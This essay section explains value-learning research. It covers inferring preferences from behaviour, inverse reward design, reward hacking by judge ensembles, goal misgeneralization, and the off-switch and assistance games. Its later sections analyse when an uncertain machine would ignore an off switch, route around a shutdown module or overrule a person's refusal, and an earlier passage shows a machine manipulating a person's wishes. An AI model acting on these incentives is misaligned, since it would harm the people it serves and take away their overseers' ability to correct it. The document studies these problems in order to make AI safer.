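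Another approach is to model people's foresight explicitly. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows that a learner can recover people's goals, whatever they believe about the future, if people choose by counting the rewards they anticipate and the learner assumes this. For example, the learner could find out that Alice wants to be healthy even if she is wrong about vegetables. This improves on a model in which people never think ahead, but it replaces one assumption about how people choose with another, and the learner may infer the wrong goals if the new assumption is false.

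### Why behaviour doesn't settle what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a system can't learn both what people want and how they choose from the same behaviour. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill, habits and biases. They give the learner exactly what she would do in every situation, and it has to find a p and R that together produce that behaviour.

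Many pairs do. For the concert-goer, each of these fits everything she will ever do:

| What she wants | How she decides | What a machine serving her wishes would do |
|---|---|---|
| Concerts, and no queues | Plans well | Get her to concerts |
| Queues, and no concerts | Always picks the worst plan for her wishes | Keep her in the queue |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Anything at all |
| To do exactly what she does | Takes the action she likes best at the moment | Keep her to her routine |

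Every reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour anyway. This is true even when the learner has data on what the person would do in every situation, so watching her in more of them doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function it can't rule out would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

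Researchers usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, again meaning the one that the shortest computer program can produce. Running the planner on the reward generates the behaviour for any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pairs in the last two rows of the table are little more than a copy of the behaviour with a short wrapper, so they are close to the simplest possible.

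The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include how biased the person is. In one experiment, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security numbers offered more or less for goods depending on those digits, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wishes would have to include how much of each offer was due to bias, which we can't determine from their behaviour alone.

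This last step is the weak one, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. Critics object that a sensible explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce such complicated behaviour. They add that a similar argument would show that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the starting state of the universe, so if physicists can do this, the argument must be flawed.

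The objection has some force against the last two rows of the table, but much less against the second. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour with a program of almost the same length, since picking the worst option takes no more code than picking the best. Simplicity therefore gives the learner hardly any reason to prefer a person's wishes to their exact opposite. Physicists can accept several descriptions that make the same predictions, but a machine that acts on someone's wishes has to choose between these descriptions because they recommend opposite actions.

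Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which both readings are plausible. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if he has four tens. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out that four tens are unlikely. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he holds them. In this hand the two goals are opposites. Someone who could read the procedure in her head might tell which goal she had by checking whether the procedure used the cards or Bob's manner. But they would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

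In everyday life, people who watched Alice play other hands would soon agree on what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann don't deny this, and conclude that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A machine can have these assumptions too, but someone has to supply them, because it can't learn them from observation alone. So the result doesn't rule out narrow value learning.

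### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

The most common assumption is noisy rationality, under which people usually choose what is best for them and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. It fits a lot of data, but real mistakes are often systematic.

Suppose a late night adds 2 to a man's wellbeing through pleasure and subtracts 3.8 through tiredness, leaving him worse off by 1.8. If he counts immediate pleasure three times over, he acts as if staying up were better by 2.2, and under the Bradley–Terry formula he stays up nine nights out of ten. A learner that applies the formula without accounting for his bias will infer that late nights are better for him by 2.2, and ten years of evidence will make that estimate nearly certain. It would then help him stay up, whereas a learner that accounted for his bias would help him get to bed.

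In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues built learners of the second kind, which allowed for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and giving too much weight to the present, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. This is an improvement if the list of biases is right. But if the man simply enjoys late nights, a learner that assumes he is biased will try to send him to bed every evening, and could take his complaints as more evidence of the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of someone's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. A more flexible method, which they call a promising first try, starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the planner to fit the person's mistakes.

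Asking people which of their choices were mistakes helps only somewhat, because their answers vary between cultures and with the order of the questions. In a 1974 experiment on a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A system that relied on one such answer would partly be learning how the question was asked.

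A more capable system poses a further problem because it can change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can either leave a person as she is or manipulate her into acting on different wishes. Suppose the best life by her present wishes scores 0.40. After the manipulation, her life would score 0.38 by those wishes but a perfect 1 by the new ones, which the machine has chosen because they are easy to satisfy. If the machine assigns a 5 per cent probability to the new wishes really being hers, manipulation has an expected score of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.38 = 0.411. This is higher than 0.40, so the machine manipulates her.

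Even a small doubt about what counts as a person's real wishes gives the machine a reason to interfere with her, if it is skilled enough to exploit that doubt. If she is also bad at getting what she wants, it has a second reason, because it could run her life better by her own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model does not yet include the idea that people should decide things for themselves.

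### Whether preferences exist outside familiar situations

Even a learner with the right assumptions would know what people want only in situations they understand. For other situations, Christiano suggested helping people deliberate and then accepting their conclusions. Dai objected that human deliberation may be safe only because of the limits people live under. He imagined someone who wants to alter his own mind so that he is completely certain God exists, and only then think further. Today he can't do it, so he keeps thinking and eventually realizes it was a bad idea. With a capable assistant, he could alter his mind before realizing this.

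Dai also quoted a real case from the online community he belonged to. One member learned about a theory of decision-making that requires people to stick to the policy they would have chosen before learning new facts, and immediately resolved to follow it from then on. They were later glad that they had had no way to make the commitment binding. A system that had learned this person's goals perfectly on the day of the resolution would presumably have helped to enforce the commitment.

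These examples still assume a right answer, which a person would reach by thinking under better conditions. Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI alignment, rejects that assumption in *Goodhart*, the last essay in a series. He argues that people are physical systems, and that ascribing preferences to a physical system means choosing a model of it. Even with complete knowledge of someone's brain, we could model her in several good ways, each with different preferences. He concludes that none of these models is the true one, so researchers should stop looking for true values and work out how to do value learning without them.

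In familiar situations this makes little practical difference, because the acceptable models agree. They all imply that the concert-goer doesn't want to spend her life in a queue. In strange enough situations they disagree. Steiner describes what happens there as "the entire notion of human preferences breaking down", and he thinks these situations hide no wonderful future that only people's true values could identify. His view contrasts with the usual fear that a proxy will lead the world away from what people truly want, perhaps past such a future.

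Many of the theorems about proxies compare a learned objective with a true one. Steiner would keep their mathematics but read them as showing how far two sets of inferred values can diverge under strong optimisation. He would judge a system by other standards. It should not model people in ways they disapprove of, settle conflicts between models in ways they dislike, or push the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to talk about their preferences. The first two standards depend on what he calls meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about how a system should interpret them. A system has to learn these from people too, and Steiner accepts that this makes the method circular.

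In a discussion of the essay, Steiner said that he wouldn't trust his own judgements in situations selected because they make those judgements strange. He would want a trustworthy system to look at such situations and avoid them. A reader replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies, but agreed that situations chosen for their strangeness are a serious problem. The distinction between situations that are merely new and those chosen for their strangeness is sensible, but a strong optimiser makes it hard to maintain because its search tends to select strange cases, as in Goodhart's curse.

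If Steiner is right, any of a range of reasonable interpretations is good enough. That makes narrow value learning look easier, at least for a system that stays in situations where the interpretations agree. For a system that has to act outside those situations, Dai's doubt also applies to meta-preferences, because people formed those in familiar circumstances too. Steiner's unsolved problems include how a system should find out what people's meta-preferences are and how it should change its own learning to respect them.

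## Inverse reward design: a stated reward used in a new environment

A system may be able to tell that people never considered a situation, even if it can't find out what they want in it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method that uses this. A designer writes a robot's reward function with particular surroundings in mind, so the robot should treat the function as evidence about what she wanted in those surroundings and stay unsure about what she wants in others.

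In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects it to encounter only lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a classifier to recognise these and bases the reward on its output. When the robot encounters lava, the classifier gives the lava a meaningless label. The resulting reward is arbitrary, so the robot may drive straight in.

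### From one written reward to many possible ones

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well on the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take every reward to be a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the weights Alice wrote, and φ̃ the average feature totals when the robot follows w̃ in training. Then

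P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃)

where w*ᵀφ̃ is the true reward for that behaviour and β says how good Alice is at choosing proxies. At β = 0 she chooses at random. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate true reward:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over all the proxies Alice could have written. Without it, a candidate that gave high reward to everything would always look likely.

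If there was no lava in training, the robot took no steps on lava under any proxy, so the weight on lava has no effect on the likelihood. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore don't change.

For example, suppose half the proxies Alice might write send the robot along a dirt path in training and half send it across the grass. The better route is worth 2 more than the other, β is 1, and four candidate true rewards start out equally likely. Alice writes a proxy that favours dirt. The robot must then choose between a direct route over one patch of lava and a detour.

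| Candidate true reward | Chance that Alice favours dirt | Probability afterwards | Value of direct route | Value of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass is bad, lava is harmless | 88% | 32% | 10 | 7 |
| Grass is bad, lava costs 20 | 88% | 32% | −10 | 7 |
| Grass is bad, lava is worth 20 | 88% | 32% | 30 | 7 |
| Grass is good, lava is harmless | 12% | 4% | 10 | 7 |

The robot has learned that Alice dislikes grass and has learned nothing about lava. If it maximises average reward, it will cross the lava, because the direct route averages 10. Hadfield-Menell told interviewer Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on AI risk research, that for all the robot knows, the new terrain could be a magic carpet that carries it to the target.

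The 2017 method therefore adds risk-averse planning. The robot samples candidate rewards and picks the route whose worst score among them is highest. Here it picks the detour, whose worst score is 7, compared with −10 for crossing the lava. If the lava were a magic carpet, this caution would make the robot give up 23 in reward.

### Caution needs a fallback

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which behaviour it favours, so the inference leaves that constant undetermined. When a planner looks for the lowest score among many candidate reward functions, these arbitrary constants can decide the result.

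To fix this, the designer must choose a reference point that has the same score under all the candidate rewards. That choice also determines what the robot does when it is very unsure. If the reference is the starting position, the robot tends to stay where it is. If the reference is the average feature totals from training, the robot tries to behave as it did in training. The second option worked best in the researchers' preliminary tests, and they suspected this was because their test maps resembled the training maps.

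Staying put is a reasonable fallback for a robot in a park. For a system that runs a power grid, doing nothing may cause a blackout, and repeating its behaviour from training may be wrong in an emergency. To choose a fallback, the designer has to know of some safe behaviour in advance, which gets harder as a system takes on tasks that nobody else can do.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They measured the share of runs in which a robot using their method entered lava, and compared it with the share for a robot that took the written reward literally.

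In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava that the designer had not considered. Another version had two sensors that agreed throughout training. In the test, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The literal robot might rely on the wrong sensor, while the cautious one headed for a target that both sensors agreed on.

The harder versions had no lava feature. Each type of terrain produced its own pattern of 50 noisy measurements, and the designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a reward directly to the measurements from 1,000 samples of the three known types. The cautious robot still mostly avoided lava, because many rewards that fitted the training terrain equally well gave lava a low score.

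In the other version, a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended only on that label. All the methods did much worse. On a map with many lava squares, the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one of them as the target, and the planner then treated that square as a target.

These results show that the method can catch an omission the designer never thought of, at least on small maps. But the inference requires solving a planning problem for each candidate proxy, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described as a bottleneck for complex environments.

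### What a stronger planner does to it

The classifier version shows that the robot can't be unsure about something new, such as lava, if its features don't distinguish it from something familiar, such as the target. A system far more capable than its designers may have richer features, but it will also reach many more situations in which those features could miss something that matters.

The candidate rewards must also include a good approximation of the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought that probably none of their candidates would have been close enough if Lavaland's terrain features had been amounts of red, green and blue. A weighted sum of colours can't, for example, favour a medium brown over both darker and lighter shades. The robot would then divide its probability among rewards that were all wrong.

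The method also requires the designer to have chosen a reward that works well in training. Suppose the agent in the power grid example was already loosening safety limits during its tests, and its designer saw only the low outage count. The method would treat the loosened limits as part of what she wanted, and a higher β would strengthen that inference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors by designers to future work.

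Even when these requirements hold, worst-case planning can rule out too many plans. Suppose the robot samples candidate weights for a new feature from a standard normal distribution, and a plan that includes one unit of that feature is otherwise worth 2 more than the fallback. With ten samples, the lowest weight averages −1.54, so the robot will usually go ahead. With 1,000, it averages −3.24, and the robot will usually reject the plan. With enough samples, it would reject any plan with a new feature, however large the known benefit. Most of what makes a far more capable system useful would be new in this sense.

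Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tried to reduce this drawback by having the robot ask the designer questions. The robot collects a batch of new environments, shows her what several candidate rewards would lead to in each, and updates its beliefs when she picks the best. Until it has learned enough, it rates plans by their lowest score, or by their mean score minus a multiple of the variance, the same rules Coste and colleagues used for reward models. On 12-by-12 grids, the robot adapted quickly to features it had not encountered before, but its caution still sometimes made it miss good outcomes, which Liampas called "blindness to success". The questions help only while the designer can judge the behaviour she sees. Uncertainty about the reward can also give a system a reason to defer to people.

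More caution doesn't help when all the candidates overrate the same option. If some lava squares looked like the target to both sensors, every candidate would score them as targets, so even their worst-case score would be high. Such squares may be rare, but by Goodhart's curse a strong planner will tend to find them.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed this problem for groups of AI judges that score answers. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

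σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, five judges reduce the variance to 44 per cent of a single judge's, a hundred reduce it only to 31 per cent, and no number can reduce it below 30 per cent. Searching for the highest-scoring answer then favours answers that the remaining error overrates. For light-tailed errors, Afrin and Shihab proved that the chosen answer's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset, where v measures the spread of the remaining error and K is the number of answers compared.

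They also proved that the judges' scores can't reveal a shared error. If five judges all give an answer 8, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 2 and all five overrate it by 6. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases. The theorem concerns judges, but the argument also applies to a planner that compares candidate rewards. Detecting a shared error requires an independent check on quality, which may not exist for results that nobody can verify.

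### Learned reward models on unfamiliar answers

Reward models have a version of Alice's problem because they learn from people's comparisons of answers, which provide little information about answers unlike the ones compared. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports that networks gave spuriously high rewards to unfamiliar cases, and that averaging five networks removed the resulting failure in one small test environment. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), the paper on ensembles by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that reward models that performed alike on familiar data could give very different rewards when used to train a language model.

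Recent work hasn't removed the problem. A 2025 survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, calls generalisation to unseen prompts, answers and language models the central obstacle in reward modelling. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes retraining the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to comparisons of answers the current policy is likely to produce. This clearly improved summaries and chat answers. But reweighting can only use comparisons people have already made, so it helps little with answers unlike any they have compared.

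In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a method more closely related to risk-averse planning. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A large error on a new answer suggests that the answer is unfamiliar, so they subtracted a multiple of the error from its reward. A 3-billion-parameter language model produced up to 512 answers per question, and each method picked one.

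| Questions | Method | Best accuracy at any number of answers | Accuracy with 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | reward model alone | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | reward minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K | penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| BBH-Hard | reward model alone | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BBH-Hard | reward minus penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| BBH-Hard | penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

BBH-Hard is a set of varied reasoning problems on which Yu and colleagues hadn't trained the small network. On these problems, strong selection by the reward model ruined the results, and choosing the most familiar-looking answer while ignoring the reward worked best. This is good evidence that a penalty for unfamiliarity can prevent much of the harm from optimising harder. It also suggests that the penalty works by keeping the system close to what it would normally write, which limits how much it can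 improve on that. An answer that looks typical but contains a subtle error would get little or no penalty.

### When the reward was right and the learned goal was wrong

Inverse reward design addresses mistakes in the reward the designer wrote. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the system remains competent but pursues a goal other than the one the reward was meant to encourage.

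Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

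The agent seems to have learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So two parts of the system had learned different substitutes for a goal that the designers had specified correctly.

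Doubt about the written reward would not have helped here, because the reward was right. A planner that looked up the reward of each square would have gone to the coin. The trained agent didn't look up rewards when it ran, and its training had never penalised it for ignoring the coin. A system trained to carry out inverse reward design could fail in the same way if it learned a habit that resembled caution only in its training environments. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024), a CoinRun agent could ask for help, but it asked too late when the decision to ask was based on its internal state, apparently because that state didn't represent the coin at all.

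Success rates can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but the baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found similar failures in other kinds of system. One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was getting. The researchers also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of asking a user for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was. It had learned to ask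 a question first, which is a warning for any plan that relies on systems consulting their users when they need to.

In another of their experiments, the agent's own growing capability created the unfamiliar situation. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While it was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience didn't distinguish chopping sustainably from chopping as fast as possible. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned restraint because a few trees grew back. In runs where trees could not regrow once all were gone, it wiped them out permanently.

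### Later work on learned goals

More varied training can help. In the CoinRun experiments, placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare cases may need special treatment. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in 10,000. An agent that always runs right loses at most a ten-thousandth of the average reward, so ordinary training may never correct it. Regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, and in that one level it may be the entire reward. The paper proves that training which minimises the largest regret rules out goal misgeneralisation, while approximately maximising average reward does not. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but didn't always find the policy the theory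 calls for. They also need a training process that can produce the levels that reveal the failure.

If training never separates the intended goal from another, the agent may learn the wrong one, however capable it becomes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general lemma that training may produce goal misgeneralisation when the environment is ambiguous between goals. It contrasts this with a result by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent that stays capable across enough changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works. Their result takes the agent's goal as given, so it gives no similar assurance about what the agent will pursue.

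Learned goals are at least not random. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained most of them on a second goal. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 kinds. Training did not specify how an agent should choose between the two, but scores fitted to some of the pairs, one score per object, correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Goals from the first stage of training still influenced agents after the second.

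These agents generally favoured shape over colour. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find a yellow line favoured colour instead, usually choosing a yellow gem over a red line. The feature an agent learns to follow evidently depends on details of the training and the objects. A language-model agent showed a milder effect in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). It reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but a key that opened nothing still influenced its behaviour.

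Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, with good accuracy even for kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to. If such predictions worked for large systems, developers could look for unintended goals before deployment. In the mazes, though, the researchers knew which features could matter and could test every pair of objects. Developers would not have a list of the features that could matter for a system that finds plans nobody has thought of.

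## Assistance games: a system that is unsure what people want

Inverse reward design uses uncertainty about the objective to keep a robot away from unfamiliar things. The same uncertainty can give a machine a reason to ask people what they want and to let them stop it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, based a general proposal for safe AI on this idea. Rohin Shah quotes the proposal's three principles in a newsletter about Russell's book *Human Compatible*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

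### An objective that only one player knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned these principles into a game between a person and a robot. Both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each possible θ, and updates it as it watches the person. Researchers now call these assistance games. In principle θ could describe a single task or everything the person cares about, so the framework covers both narrow and ambitious value learning.

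Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't specify whether the inferred reward should depend on what happens to the person or to the robot. A robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted her reward would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot is rewarded when she gets her coffee.

Because they share a score, the person also has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, she makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. A robot that assumed she was acting alone would conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot infers that she values them equally and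 makes 50 of each, worth 50.

### Why an unsure machine accepts a veto

A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether doubt about the objective removes that reason. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an act worth U to a person, and only she knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

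A rational person allows the act exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting therefore gives U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, for an average of E[max(U, 0)]. This can't be less than E[U], the average from acting, or less than 0, the value of switching off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than acting or switching off.

The argument needs her decision to depend on U. If she were equally likely to block good acts and bad ones, waiting for her decision would never be better than choosing the better of acting and switching off.

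Real people make mistakes, which changes the result. Suppose the act is worth +10 or −10, the machine assigns probability p to the act being good, and the person judges wrongly one time in ten. Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If the machine defers to the person, she allows nine-tenths of the good acts and one-tenth of the bad ones, so deferring is worth 9p − (1 − p), or 10p − 1.

| Belief that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Value of deferring to someone who errs one time in ten |
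|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

At 60 per cent confidence the machine defers, because deferring has an expected value of 5 and acting only 2. At 95 per cent it acts, because acting is then worth 9 and deferring 8.5. It switches at 90 per cent, which is also how often the person is right. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal, the machine stops deferring once its confidence exceeds the person's reliability.

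The better a machine predicts what people want, the less it gains from asking them. Even with someone who never errs, the gain falls from 4 to 0.1 between the first row and the last. A more capable machine may also propose plans that are harder to judge. If the person judging them were wrong three times in ten, the machine would stop deferring once its belief that a plan was good reached 70 per cent. Higher stakes make the machine defer for longer. If a bad act cost 1,000 instead of 10, the machine wouldn't act without her approval until its belief reached about 99.9 per cent, provided it had estimated the loss correctly.

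Ignoring a veto isn't always wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. When the machine's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², they show that its gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(correction)

where π′ is how much the person's chance of approving rises per unit of value, and a correction means that she overrules the machine's best guess. The machine gains from waiting when it is very unsure and her approval closely follows value. It loses when it is already confident and she often overrules it.

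Designers could make a machine less certain than its evidence warrants. In the table's example, a machine that should be 95 per cent sure but defers anyway loses only 0.5. But a machine that has to choose among many acts, as a far more capable system would, also needs its beliefs to decide which one to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty reduced the machine's value to the person more sharply as the number of possible acts grew.

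### A sign error

The off-switch theorem assumes that the machine's prior and reward model are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens when they aren't. (A system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and CIRL is the older name for assistance games.)

In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. In a tenth of games, a programmer's sign error makes the machine calculate the −50 as +54. A faulty machine therefore takes the risky act whatever the person tells it, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In one game in twenty, the machine is faulty and the risky act is worth −50, which lowers the average value per game by 2.5. The other games can't make up for this, because none is worth more than 2.

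An off switch alone doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that it should ignore the switch. If engineers hard-code the machine to obey the switch, the person can order the safe act and shut the machine down if it does anything else. This strategy earns 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the machine can find a route to the risky act that avoids the states where the switch works, the average is negative again.

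Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't reliably solve the problem either. If the reward is large, even a working machine switches itself off. If the reward equals what the machine expects to receive once it reaches the switch, it accepts shutdown when avoiding the switch would lose it a little reward, but it avoids the switch when it can gain a little, for instance by using the switch's hardware for something else.

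Carey concludes that a shutdown button is for emergencies in which other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on those safeguards. He recommends a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module, even when its prior or reward function is wrong. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one. The more ways a system has to act, the harder it is to be sure that none of them gets around the module.

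### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection, which he called the problem of fully updated deference, applies even if nobody has made a programming error. As Shah summarises it, an uncertain machine gathers information until it can't reduce its uncertainty further, then maximises the average of the objectives it still thinks possible. That average is itself a fixed objective, so the machine has the usual reasons to disable its off switch.

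Some doubt may remain at that point, but it no longer gives the machine a reason to ask. Suppose the machine can predict with certainty that a person will refuse a plan. It is equally likely that she is biased against the plan, which would be worth 30 to her, or that she is right to refuse, because it would be worth −10. The plan is worth 10 on average, so the machine goes ahead. Her refusal can't change its decision, because she would refuse in either case.

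This can't happen in the original theorem, where a rational person refuses only bad plans. It can happen once the machine allows for human error, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument suggests that the machine often can't tell from behaviour alone whether a refusal was an error. A machine that learns quickly may therefore defer only until it can predict the person's answers.

### Asking without obeying

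*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why an uncertain machine might not defer. The first is that it might not value learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likened deferring to gathering free information. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 showing that free information never makes a decision worse on average. But the theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability.

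Designers may not want the first assumption to hold. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes prefer not to learn, because new evidence might be misleading and lead them away from a good choice. The worst-case planning that kept robots out of lava also gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so using it to make a machine safer in one way could weaken the case for deference. The second assumption is hard to meet because exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated machine would probably know that its own updating could fail.

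Second, the machine might learn the wrong thing. Suppose an assistant can book an expensive hotel for Alice and estimates that the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Deferring to her is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If there is a chance ε that her answer is misleading, because she lies, deceives herself or speaks over a bad phone line, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant should book without asking if ε is more than about 1.2 per cent.

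Neth also points out that deferring differs from learning, because a machine that defers has to do what the person says. In the table's last column, a machine that was 95 per cent sure the act was good would still be 68 per cent sure after hearing "no". If it were then free to decide for itself, it would go ahead.

This is sensible if the machine's prior is reasonable, because the machine then overrules people mostly when they are wrong. But Russell and his colleagues started from the difficulty of writing down the right objective, and the right prior over objectives may be just as hard to write down. Neth adds that a machine that nearly always defers could still do irreversible damage on the rare occasion when it doesn't. This criticism seems right, but it shows only that uncertainty can't guarantee deference, not that uncertainty makes a machine less safe than a fixed objective would.

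### Longer games and the price of a question

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes the off-switch game one assumption at a time. The original game lasts one round, so a machine loses no future opportunities by shutting down. In a game of 100 rounds, a machine told to shut down after its first proposal learns that the proposal was bad. But it has 99 rounds left in which it might propose something better, so it does nothing that round and stays on. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", fixes this, because she can then reject a proposal without ending the game. If she tells the machine to shut down instead, it learns that nothing else it could do is worth doing.

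People are also worse at judging long plans than single actions. Freedman and Gleave suggest that people could approve only plans in which the system asks again before each small step. A reader replied that small steps aren't necessarily easy to judge. If someone had to approve each bit that a machine sent over the internet, she would have no idea what she was approving.

Asking so many questions also takes up people's time and attention. In the table, with someone who errs one time in ten, asking is worth 3 more than acting when the machine is 60 per cent sure, and 1 more when it is 80 per cent sure. If a question takes time and attention worth 2, a machine that is 80 per cent sure won't ask. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug or touches a cushion, which would make it safe but almost useless.

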